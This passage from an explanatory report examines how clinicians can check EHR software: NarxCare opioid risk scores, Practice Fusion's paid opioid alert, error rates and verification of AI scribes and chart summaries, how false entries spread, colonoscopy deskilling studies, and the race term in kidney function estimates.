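Dividing 504 by 8 gives 63, the first two digits of the score. The last digit is the number of active prescriptions, which is two here, so the score is 632. Only about 1% of patients score 600 or more.

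A doctor can follow this arithmetic but can't repeat it for her own patient, because the ranks come from tables that differ from state to state. The manual prints only sample tables, and the one for opioid dose doesn't match the manual's example. The table's highest category, "120 or more", has a rank of 26 for the most recent two months, but the patient in the example has a rank of 74 for a dose of 1,640. Anyone who used the printed table would get a score of roughly 440 instead of 632.

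The total also combines dose and number of prescribers, which a doctor would want to consider separately. A high dose from one doctor and a low dose from many doctors can both produce a middling score, though the first patient may have cancer and a stable prescription and the second may be collecting pills. Kate Nicholson of the National Pain Advocacy Center told Medscape that patients at group practices may score higher because they appear to have several prescribers. The sample table supports her concern, because it gives one prescriber in two months a rank of 19 and four a rank of 64, whether or not the four work in the same practice.

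The labels can mislead too. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) describes a woman who takes a sedative and has never received an opioid, but has a narcotic score of 30. The company calls this an "awareness value", meant to remind the doctor that adding an opioid to a sedative would be dangerous. The reminder is medically sound, but a doctor who doesn't know about it could take the number as evidence of past opioid use. When data are missing, the software shows "OOO", according to the 2024 manual. A doctor could easily misread this as 000, the score of a patient who has taken nothing.

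### NarxCare's overdose score

The fourth number, called the Overdose Risk Score, also runs from 000 to 999. It comes from a logistic regression that compared about 5,000 people who died of an unintentional overdose in one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016 with 500,000 patients who did not. The 2023 version used nine inputs, and the heaviest was the total opioid dose over the past year. The 2024 manual describes a newer version with ten:

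| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Past treatment with medication for opioid addiction | 30.4% |
| High-risk opioid prescriptions in the past year | 18.9% |
| Male sex | 15.8% |
| Number of pharmacies in the past year | 10.1% |
| Age, highest for middle-aged patients | up to 6.3% |
| Overlapping opioid or sedative prescriptions | 6.1% |
| More than six opioid prescriptions in the past year | 4.9% |
| Three further inputs on opioid use | under 1% each |

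These percentages show which inputs affect the model's scores most, but they are not coefficients, and nobody could calculate a score from them. They also don't describe the individual patient. The manual uses the same 15.8% for male sex to explain the scores of two men, one scoring 380 and the other 320.

The man with a score of 320 is 56 years old, and his only controlled prescription in the past year was for testosterone. His score comes from his age and sex. In the data used to build the model, people scoring 300 to 399 had about 14 times the odds of an overdose death compared with people scoring under 200. A doctor who saw only the number might reasonably think he had a worrying history with opioids.

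The most heavily weighted input, whether a patient has taken medication for opioid addiction, has a similar problem. Patients who have taken it die of overdoses more often than other patients, so the weighting may well be statistically right. But doctors prescribe that medication to prevent overdoses. A doctor who thinks the score measures dangerous behaviour may become more suspicious of a patient because he sought treatment.

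Bamboo Health has changed how it describes the score's purpose. Its 2023 overview called the score an indicator of "the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death". According to the 2024 manual, the score "does not predict" whether a patient will die of an overdose and only measures how closely the patient resembles people who did. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that marketing materials, which described the score as only for raising awareness, conflicted with user guides that matched score ranges to actions. One guidance sheet for NarxCare scores suggests that, when a patient's medications overlap, the clinician discuss the concern and consider lowering the dose or stopping some of them. Both documents add that clinicians should not rely on the scores alone.

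### How accurate the overdose score is

The 2024 manual reports a precision, or positive predictive value, of 73% in a second state, but its other figures imply a value of about 3%. The test covered about 400 people who died of an overdose and 32,000 who did not. Sensitivity was 75%, and specificity (the share of survivors the score left unflagged) was 73%. The score would therefore have flagged about 300 of the people who died and 8,640 of the survivors. The stated 73% is correct only for a sample in which half the patients died, but a doctor could easily take it to mean that 73 of every 100 flagged patients died of an overdose.

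In practice the share would be even lower, because about 1.2% of the people in the test had died of an overdose, compared with 0.03% of the US population in 2022.

The older version did much worse in the second state. It flagged 63% of the people who died and 59% of those who didn't, so it barely distinguished between them. Bamboo Health pointed out that by then illicit opioids, which don't appear in prescription records, were causing many more of the deaths. That is a fair explanation, but it is also a reason to doubt that any score based on prescriptions can find most of the people at risk.

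Independent evidence is limited. McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies of the overdose score, all with small groups of patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score somewhat predicted opioid-related outcomes, about as well as simple "red flag" rules. Nobody had published results by race, sex or insurance, or tested whether using the score helped patients. Bamboo Health (2024) cites a federally funded study that judged NarxCare effective as an "initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener". Even effective screening would not show what happens to patients after a clinician sees the score.

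In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the 2023 model from its published inputs, using California's prescription database and a national database of insurance claims. Their versions had a precision of 1% to 32%, compared with the 75% that Bamboo Health had reported for its training data. They suggested that undisclosed inputs or processing steps might explain the difference.

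The 75% also assumes that half the patients died, which is a simpler explanation for much of the gap. In the rebuilt models, the outcome occurred in about 1% of the California patients and 11% of the insured ones. At those rates, Bamboo Health's own sensitivity of 57% and specificity of 81% would give a precision of about 3% and 27%, which is within the range Wang and colleagues found. The rebuilt models also predicted different outcomes, treatment for addiction and opioid-related diagnoses, because neither database recorded overdose deaths in a usable form. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these differences limit the comparison. Their study shows that specialists had trouble interpreting the company's headline figure, but not that the score is less accurate than Bamboo Health claims.

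### What the scores did to prescribing

Patients have complained for years that doctors and pharmacists refuse them pain medicine because of a score. One patient, Amirault, told LAist she was convinced her scores had counted against her, since "being sick and having a bunch of surgeries and different doctors" raises them. She can't confirm this because no doctor had ever mentioned a score to her. Beverly Schechtman of The Doctor Patient Forum, a patients' group, told Medscape that people can't see, challenge or correct their scores.

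The Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit, said prescribers feared prosecution as "over-prescribers" if they gave opioids to someone with a high score, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023). Some clinicians find the product useful, but Bobby Mukkamala, then president-elect of the American Medical Association, told Medscape that many people give it more weight than it deserves.

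These accounts are plausible, but they don't show how often a score changed a prescription. Opioid prescriptions have fallen by nearly half since 2012, and NarxCare is one of many possible causes. Doctors also see the prescription history itself, and some refuse treatment because of it alone. A state could separate the two effects by switching the scores on in some counties before others and comparing what doctors prescribed.

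The Veterans Health Administration has done much more of this work for its own tool, STORM, which estimates the risk of overdose and suicide. Its developers specified that the score was for choosing patients for a case review. They tested the model on more than 1.1 million patients, and later studies used randomised designs to measure its effect on patients' health. STORM has faults, including worse predictions for older, female and non-white veterans, but McElfresh and colleagues could describe them because the developers had looked for them.

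Bamboo Health declined to be interviewed by Medscape. It has argued that Congress excluded software like NarxCare from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversight, and says it gives clients information about its algorithms. On its page for patients, it argues that combining many factors makes it less likely that any one of them will unduly sway a clinician. That may be true of a doctor who reads the whole report, but one who reads only the score can't tell which factors produced it.

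The Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the FDA to take NarxCare off the market. The agency rejected the petition in July 2023 because the request was outside the scope of its petition process, as Anson reported in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*. The Doctor Patient Forum filed a second petition in spring 2025, asking for a formal review and disclosure of the algorithms. It had drawn more than 1,000 comments by May, when the FDA was still accepting them. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues still described NarxCare as having avoided review before sale. The month before, the FDA had issued new guidance on decision-support software that loosened some of its earlier positions, according to the National Law Review.

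A clinician can make the first of the four checks for NarxCare, because the same report lists the patient's prescriptions and she can see whether one belongs to somebody else. She can also judge part of the rationale if she opens the list of contributing factors and sees, for example, that a man's score is based on his age and sex. Checking performance requires matching death records to prescriptions, which state governments are well placed to do. So far, only Bamboo Health and a few academic teams have published such checks.

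### An alert that an opioid maker paid for

In January 2020, Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that sold an EHR to medical practices, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations and admitted to a kickback scheme. According to the Department of Justice's press release, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly over many hours. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) reports that Practice Fusion received the money and describes the case as the department's first criminal action against an EHR company. The settlement called the opioid maker only "Pharma Co. X".

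The alert was a rule that showed a message when a patient's record met certain criteria, and it involved no machine learning. A hypothetical example is "if the patient has reported pain at two visits and has no pain plan on file, show the treatment options". The real alert had a drop-down menu of options that included an opioid, according to The Verge Today. A doctor could have followed every step of such a rule in a few seconds.

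The clinician couldn't see who had written the alert. Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations* reports that drug companies helped set the criteria for which patients triggered an alert, and that the alerts didn't always reflect accepted medical standards. MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme* reports that the software produced more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019. The payment was about $1 million, or less than half a cent per alert.

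The cost score's target was also hidden, but its developers had chosen a convenient measure that turned out to be a poor one. Practice Fusion's alert had a purpose that its users would have rejected if they had known about it, and the company had a financial reason not to tell them. The alert also looked like ordinary clinical advice, so a doctor who followed it may have thought she was following a guideline.

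Checking the inputs and the calculation would again have found nothing wrong, since the patient was in pain and the rule worked as designed. Checking the rationale could have exposed the problem. A pain specialist or pharmacist with the full criteria could have compared them with published guidelines and asked why the menu offered a long-acting opioid to patients for whom the guidelines didn't recommend one. A doctor who saw one alert at a time had much less evidence of a problem, because the menu also contained reasonable choices.

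The result of a performance check would have depended on what the checker chose to count. The sponsor's measure was the number of extended-release prescriptions, so by that measure the alert succeeded if it raised sales. Practice Fusion had the data to compare prescribing before and after the alert, so it could have seen the harm the alert risked causing. Federal prosecutors, led on the criminal side by the US Attorney's Office in Vermont, established the alert's purpose by investigating the payment.

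## Can AI-written notes and filled-in fields be traced back to the record?

Clinicians can trace many AI-written statements back to the chart or conversation they came from, if the software keeps that source and they have time to open it. They can't find omissions this way, because links accompany only what the software wrote. Unlike Practice Fusion's alert, a large language model (LLM) has no list of criteria to read, so clinicians have to check its text against the source.

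### From the chart to the signed note

When a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's chart, the software first gathers material for the model to read. If the whole chart is too long, a search program picks out passages. A common method converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, and selects the passages whose numbers are closest to those for the request. If the search misses a passage, the model can't include it in the summary, and the doctor may see no sign that it exists.

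An ambient scribe works from a recording, which speech-recognition software turns into a transcript. Software that drafts replies to patients uses the patient's message and parts of her chart, such as her medicines and recent results.

The software then combines this material with instructions from the vendor or the hospital to form the prompt, the full text that the model receives. Instructions can cause omissions too. If they limit the summary to active problems, the model may leave out a serious drug reaction from 2011. The model usually picks words partly at random, so it can produce two different summaries of the same chart.

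Some products link sentences in the note to passages in the chart. The model may write these links itself, or a second program may look for matching passages after the model has finished. If a second program adds the link, it leads to a passage that resembles the sentence, but the model may not have relied on that passage.

The doctor reads the draft, edits it if she wants to and signs it, and the EHR stores it under her name like any other note. Anyone who wants to check the note against its source a year later needs the recording or the passages that the model used. If the hospital has deleted the recording, the note may be the only account of the conversation.

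| Feature | What the software reads | What the clinician compares the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Chart summary | Passages from the chart | The chart |
| Ambient scribe | A recording of the visit | The conversation |
| Drafted reply | The patient's message and parts of the chart | The message, the chart and current medical advice |
| Suggested diagnosis, code or order | A note, transcript or chart | The evidence for that entry |

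Epic, which has 43.7% of the acute-care EHR market, sells products of all these kinds. In February 2026 it released AI Charting, which listens to a visit and uses the conversation to draft the note and queue up orders. Epic reported at the time that clinicians were using its chart summaries more than 16 million times a month. Over 200 organisations were using another product, Penny, to automate billing codes. Fierce Healthcare reported that by August the charting tool was live in more than 70 specialties and the summaries at over 300 organisations. Drafted replies to patient messages are older. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that live pilots between 2023 and 2025 had mainly used Epic's message inbox, often with OpenAI's GPT-4.

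### Comparison instead of recalculation

Unlike a NEWS2 total, which has one correct value for a given set of observations, a chart summary can be written in many acceptable ways. Even if an analyst reproduced a draft word for word, that would not show that any sentence in it was true.

Suppose the summary of the invented patient's chart reads: "Type 2 diabetes and a previous stroke. Takes warfarin. Chest scan in June showed no pneumonia." Warfarin is a drug that prevents blood clots. The summary contains four different errors:

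| Error | In the summary | In the chart | What the doctor finds through a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A previous stroke | No stroke anywhere | No passage, or one that doesn't mention a stroke |
| Distorted emphasis | Type 2 diabetes | "Possible" diabetes, with a repeat test due | The word "possible", if she reads the passage |
| Outdated fact | Takes warfarin | On warfarin in March, stopped in May | The March note, which supports the sentence |
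| Omission | Nothing | A lung nodule in June that needs another scan | No link, because there is no sentence |

Links from an AI-written summary to the record work best against fabrication. If the summary mentions a stroke and the linked note doesn't, the doctor knows that something is wrong. Links can also show that the summary dropped the word "possible" from the original note. They don't help when every sentence is accurate but the summary has three lines on an old ankle sprain and half a line on chest pain. Links reveal omissions only by chance. If the summary leaves out a nodule, for example, a doctor will find it if she follows the link for "no pneumonia" to the June scan and reads to the end of the report.

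Real errors can be just as small. A patient in England was told in a letter or note that they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis, when the test result had read "null demyelination". The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports the case, which comes from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England. Other AI scribes swapped a drug for one with a similar name and left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription.

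The source can also be wrong. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which the interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. Ten of the 20 were mistakes in translating the patient's words, and the scribes repeated 8 and 10 of those. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would have remembered the same wrong statement, so comparing the note with her memory would not have exposed the mistake.

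### How often the notes are wrong

Physicians at UC Davis Health in California rated drafts from an ambient scribe during a pilot in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 356 of the 7,545 notes. The physicians found omissions in 18% of them, invented statements in 11.5%, and remarks from the visit that the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed in 9.3%. In one case, the scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. About two-thirds of the notes had no problems, but 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

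The 18% figure for omissions is probably too low. Each physician reported whether the drafts from her own visits lacked anything she would have included, typically about four hours after the visit. The survey therefore missed any omission that she had also forgotten.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used AI models as reviewers instead. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Some consultations were recordings of clinicians with actors, others came from a public collection of American visits, and the researchers wrote the rest. The researchers found at least one confirmed error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

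These figures depended heavily on the reviewing standard. For about a fifth of the notes, the researchers gave one model the same list of possible errors twice, first with a strict instruction and then with a lenient one. The model accepted 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes in that sample with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. Two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they reviewed, so the strict count includes few false ones. But one of them also reviewed nine serious possible errors that the models had rejected, and judged all nine to be real. A hospital that compares two vendors' error rates therefore learns little unless both vendors used the same standard.

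Error rates also look lower when counted per sentence than per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, who found invented content in 1.47% of sentences; 44% of these inventions were serious enough to affect care. If such errors were spread at random, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain an invention and 18% a serious one. The real shares would be lower if errors tend to cluster in the same notes.

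Notes written by people aren't a fully reliable standard either. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. These counts may overstate the problem, since doctors may leave out details that don't matter.

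Direct comparisons of AI and human notes are more useful. The census by Fox and colleagues describes a study by Reddy and coauthors in which 30 raters, who didn't know who had written each note, scored human notes above those of eleven AI scribes on every measure of quality. In a vendor's comparison, reviewers reported invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. AI notes probably contain more errors than careful human ones, but by a smaller margin than "one in three" suggests.

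### What clinicians catch before they sign

Vendors and officials often point out that a clinician reviews every draft. Physicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe as long as they reviewed each note before submitting it.

Hospitals and governments don't always enforce that condition. In May 2026, Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, reported on 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for doctors. Nine of them invented clinical information in tests, such as referrals and test orders, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Spence also found that users didn't have to confirm they had checked a note, and she recommended making this mandatory. The responsible minister replied that "doctors make any final decisions" on matters such as prescribing (CP24, 2026). The tests were part of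 the purchasing process, so doctors may now have newer versions.

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians catch errors in AI-written replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 physicians missed each error, and the average physician missed two-thirds of them. Only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited.

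Source links would not have helped these 20 physicians much. One draft misspelled a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, which a link to the patient's chart wouldn't correct. The other two drafts missed emergencies. One missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the other gave general advice on stomach viruses for a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The physicians already had the source they needed, because the patient's message came with the draft, but only five of the 20 noticed the problem in the draft about the child.

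Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Omissions may therefore be no harder for an expert to notice than other mistakes when the source is a single short message, but this may not hold for a nine-year chart.

The simulation was small, and no physicians wrote replies from scratch for comparison. Some might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a misleading draft. But afterwards 90% of participants said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe, which fits the automation bias found in other experiments.

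A signature, or even a statement of review, is also weak evidence that anyone compared the text with its source. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a draft from Epic's tool that already ended with a statement that a named person had reviewed and edited it. Edit counts are only slightly better evidence. Physicians at UC Davis left unchanged 14.9% of the drafts that had editing data, but a doctor may leave a note unchanged after reading it carefully and finding it correct.

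### Time saved and time spent checking

Checking every statement in a summary against the record takes far longer than a busy clinician has. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians compared 13,290 statements from hospital summaries with the patients' notes, with three clinicians judging each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. At that rate, checking a summary with 30 statements would take more than an hour. A doctor who had treated the patient would be much faster because she would recognise most of the facts, but she would then be relying on memory instead of the record.

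AI-drafted replies to patients save too little time to allow for much checking. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply in a study by NYU researchers. That is enough time to reread the patient's message but not to search the chart. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), apparently the same study, found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that never received an answer, which gave staff more text to read.

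Checking a draft also means looking for what it leaves out. Researchers compared AI drafts with real replies, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context and in some cases could add editing work. A doctor who has to look up the missing context may find it quicker to write the reply herself.

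The case for chart summaries is stronger, because many doctors don't have time to read the whole chart. Fierce Healthcare reported that 68% of users in an Epic survey said summaries that included notes from other organisations had shown them information they wouldn't otherwise have found. Epic was surveying its own customers, but the claim is plausible. A summary that leaves out one of ten important facts still helps a doctor who would have found only six, but it leaves a doctor who has stopped reading the whole chart worse informed than before.

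### Software that checks the software

Another model can do some of the comparing. VeriFact, built by Chung and colleagues, splits a summary into separate statements and searches the patient's record for the facts most relevant to each. An LLM then assesses whether those facts support the statement and gives a reason for its verdict. In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason doctors had put a man on a breathing tube. VeriFact marked this as unsupported because nurses' notes showed that he had needed the tube for a procedure.

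In the headline figures, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of statements, while clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%. These two figures come from different kinds of statement. For whole sentences, VeriFact agreed with the consensus on 92.7% and the clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7%. For short single claims, the figures were almost the same, at 88.8% and 88.5%. The comparison also favours the software, because two people who each make occasional mistakes usually agree with each other less often than either agrees with a group's consensus.

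High overall agreement can also hide poor detection of errors. If 90% of a summary's statements are correct, a checker that approved everything would be right 90% of the time. Clinicians disagreed most about doubtful statements. When at least one of the three clinicians judged a short claim from an AI-written summary to be unsupported, their agreement was only 34%.

VeriFact checks only what is in the text, so it can't find omissions. Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM reviewers could find them if asked. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often a reviewer gave the faulty note the lower score (guessing would give 0.5). The rate across eight reviewer designs was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the question or taking several votes didn't make the detection of omissions usable.

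It did help to have the software list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two methods that did this flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. If 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the method would flag about 55 of those and 53 of the complete notes, so about half its warnings would be right and it would miss about 95 faulty notes. Both methods also failed when the missing fact was mentioned elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section left out a finding but the conclusion referred to it.

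For chart summaries, a list of every fact would be far too long, so the software has to select the ones that matter. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026) trained a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before LLMs were common, to learn which sentences doctors tend to carry over from a chart. They then used it to look for omissions in AI-written summaries of 25 hospital stays. Clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a method that used LLMs throughout. The check took less than 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents.

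That average generously counts an omission if either of two clinicians confirmed it, and nobody knows how many more the software missed. A model trained on past summaries may also learn to overlook what they usually left out. If doctors at that hospital rarely mentioned a patient's home circumstances, the software is unlikely to flag their absence. Still, a doctor can check a list of five or six missing facts in a minute or two, whereas a link on an existing sentence cannot show her what was left out.

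### How a wrong entry spreads

An error in a note can mislead the next person who reads it, and one in a structured field, such as a diagnosis code, can also trigger actions by other software without anyone reading the note.

In the best-documented case, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London was invited to diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that his record contained a summary by Anima Health's AI tool, Annie. The summary wrongly listed type 2 diabetes, likely heart disease and several medicines. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. The summary also gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

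According to the NHS's representative, a member of staff noticed and corrected the mistakes, but then got distracted and saved the original version, so the mistakes still entered the record. Nolan presumes the false diagnosis led to the screening letter, which seems very likely but isn't proven. When the man came in for a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them found the AI-written summary in his record.

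The diagnosis could plausibly spread further, though the London case doesn't document this. A doctor could copy it into her next note, and a colleague who saw it in three notes might think it had been confirmed three times. Software that suggests billing codes could turn it into a claim for diabetes care. Epic sells both a tool that drafts notes and one that automates coding, so the text could pass from one to the other with little human attention.

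A false diagnosis could also change a risk score. In an invented heart-disease score, a patient whose other inputs add up to −2.4 has a ten-year risk of 8%. If a false diabetes code adds 0.6, the risk rises to 14%, above the 10% at which English GPs consider a statin. Wrong diagnosis codes have had this effect in practice with QRISK2, although no language model was involved. Out-of-date inputs can also make a score wrong, but an old pulse reading will eventually be replaced by a new one, while a diabetes diagnosis can stay in the record for life.

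Once a mistake is in the record, later checks may confirm it. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, and Chung and colleagues warn that it can retrieve an error from an old note even after a clinician has corrected it in a newer one. Source links have the same weakness. If a doctor clicks on "type 2 diabetes" in a new summary and the link leads to a note signed by a colleague, she has no easy way to see that an AI tool wrote that line.

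Acting automatically on extracted text can also help patients. At The Christ Hospital in Ohio, Epic's software picks out unexpected findings in radiology reports and prompts follow-up. Epic's *Real Results Right Now* reports that the hospital detects 69% of lung cancers early, compared with 46% nationally. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the software, since hospitals also differ in their patients and screening programmes. But if the software misses a nodule, it sends no prompt, and staff who are used to prompts may not look for it themselves.

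The effects of an omission are harder to see than those of a false diagnosis. Fox and colleagues tested three scribes and found that the largest group of errors was missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. If a scribe leaves out a new penicillin allergy and nobody fills in the allergy field, a prescribing alert that checks only that field will give no warning. The patient also won't get a puzzling letter that hints at the error, and may be the only person who knows about the allergy when a doctor next prescribes an antibiotic.

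## What happens when users no longer know the reasoning a feature replaced?

Checking a risk score or an AI-written note requires someone who could have produced it without the software. Clinicians may lose that ability through disuse (deskilling), and people who train with the tool may never acquire it. A hospital or a whole profession can also lose track of why a formula was written the way it was.

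The evidence for deskilling comes mainly from one study of a tool outside the EHR, and a later trial did not find the same effect. Even less is known about trainees. A race adjustment that stayed in kidney test results for more than 20 years is a well-documented case of neglected reasoning.

### Do experienced clinicians lose skills?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often doctors found adenomas in colonoscopies done without the software, before and after they had started using it.

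Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial. It then turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers examined colonoscopies from about three months before and three months after the introduction, leaving out the first 100 at each centre after it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
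|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates, as one would expect if those rates were partly due to luck. Budzyń and colleagues raise most of these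 problems. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The last row of the table gives another reason for doubt. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it arrived, although earlier trials found that such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have overstated the benefit because using AI on other days had already made the doctors worse at working without it. A change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection both with and without the software, and this explanation seems at least as likely.

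If the effect is real, the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill in the usual sense. Budzyń and colleagues think they may have become less focused and less motivated when the software was off. These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months. Their attention might return within days, without the retraining that a lost skill would need.

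A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The plausible change in the odds of finding a polyp ranges from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, whereas the odds in the Polish study fell by 31%.

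The two results may not conflict, since both would fit if doctors had missed only small growths. The Norwegian measure left out polyps under 5 mm, which an inattentive doctor would miss most easily, and in Poland the average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change. The Norwegian doctors also knew they were in a trial, and they lost the software altogether instead of getting it back every few days. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a third colonoscopy study, by Okumura and coauthors, calls that study's findings "a reassuring signal".

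The 6-point figure can't be applied to a sepsis alert, because spotting a growth on a video is a different task from noticing that a patient has become quieter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only the Polish study, so its search turned up no comparable test of a risk score, an auto-populated field or an ambient scribe.

### Skills that trainees never learn

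Researchers can measure whether a doctor's skill fades by testing the doctor before and after they start using an AI feature. A trainee who learns with the feature has no earlier skill level to compare against, so a study needs a second group who learn without it.

Pedersen and colleagues had no such group, but seven of their doctors were still fairly new, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The software helped these doctors, who found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had it and 39.5% while they used it. After it was removed, their adjusted results were no better than at the start. Their unadjusted rate was still 36.3%, but their patients in this last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences make polyps more likely.

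Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the software caused neither deskilling nor lasting learning. But new doctors might be expected to improve over the 17 months or so that, on average, separated the first phase from the last, and the results would look the same if the software had kept them from learning. The trial data can't rule out either explanation, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also didn't test doctors who use the software from their first day, because every participant had done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand.

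Experienced staff worry about how EHR features affect clinicians' skills, but no one has measured the effect. Michael Kennedy, an intensive care nurse in San Diego, told Cockerell, a journalist at Coda, that new nurses who work to a stream of alerts might not develop the intuition that older nurses have. Joe-Ann Fergus, who heads the Massachusetts Nurses Association, says in Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* that deskilling has already begun where AI helps with triage, and that newer clinicians are most at risk. She gives no data, and her union was in a contract dispute with a hospital network at the time.

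Nurses who never calculate a score like NEWS2 themselves may be less able to spot errors in it. A nurse who has added it up by hand hundreds of times knows that the breathing rate alone can add 3 points, so she will be suspicious of a total based on an old rate. Nurses who have only seen the total have had less reason to learn this, but they could still learn it in a classroom, and hospitals could test them by asking them to score a paper chart.

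### The race term in kidney results

The best-documented case of neglected reasoning is a piece of arithmetic that laboratories did automatically. Measuring how fast the kidneys filter blood is slow and complicated, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. Doctors use the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) to set drug doses, stage kidney disease and refer patients to specialists. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL, the 2009 version of the formula was

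eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if the patient is Black

A 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 had an eGFR of 18, or 21 if his doctor considered him Black. American patients can start building up waiting time for a donor kidney when their eGFR is 20 or lower, so the equation's race term could delay the start of a Black man's waiting time.

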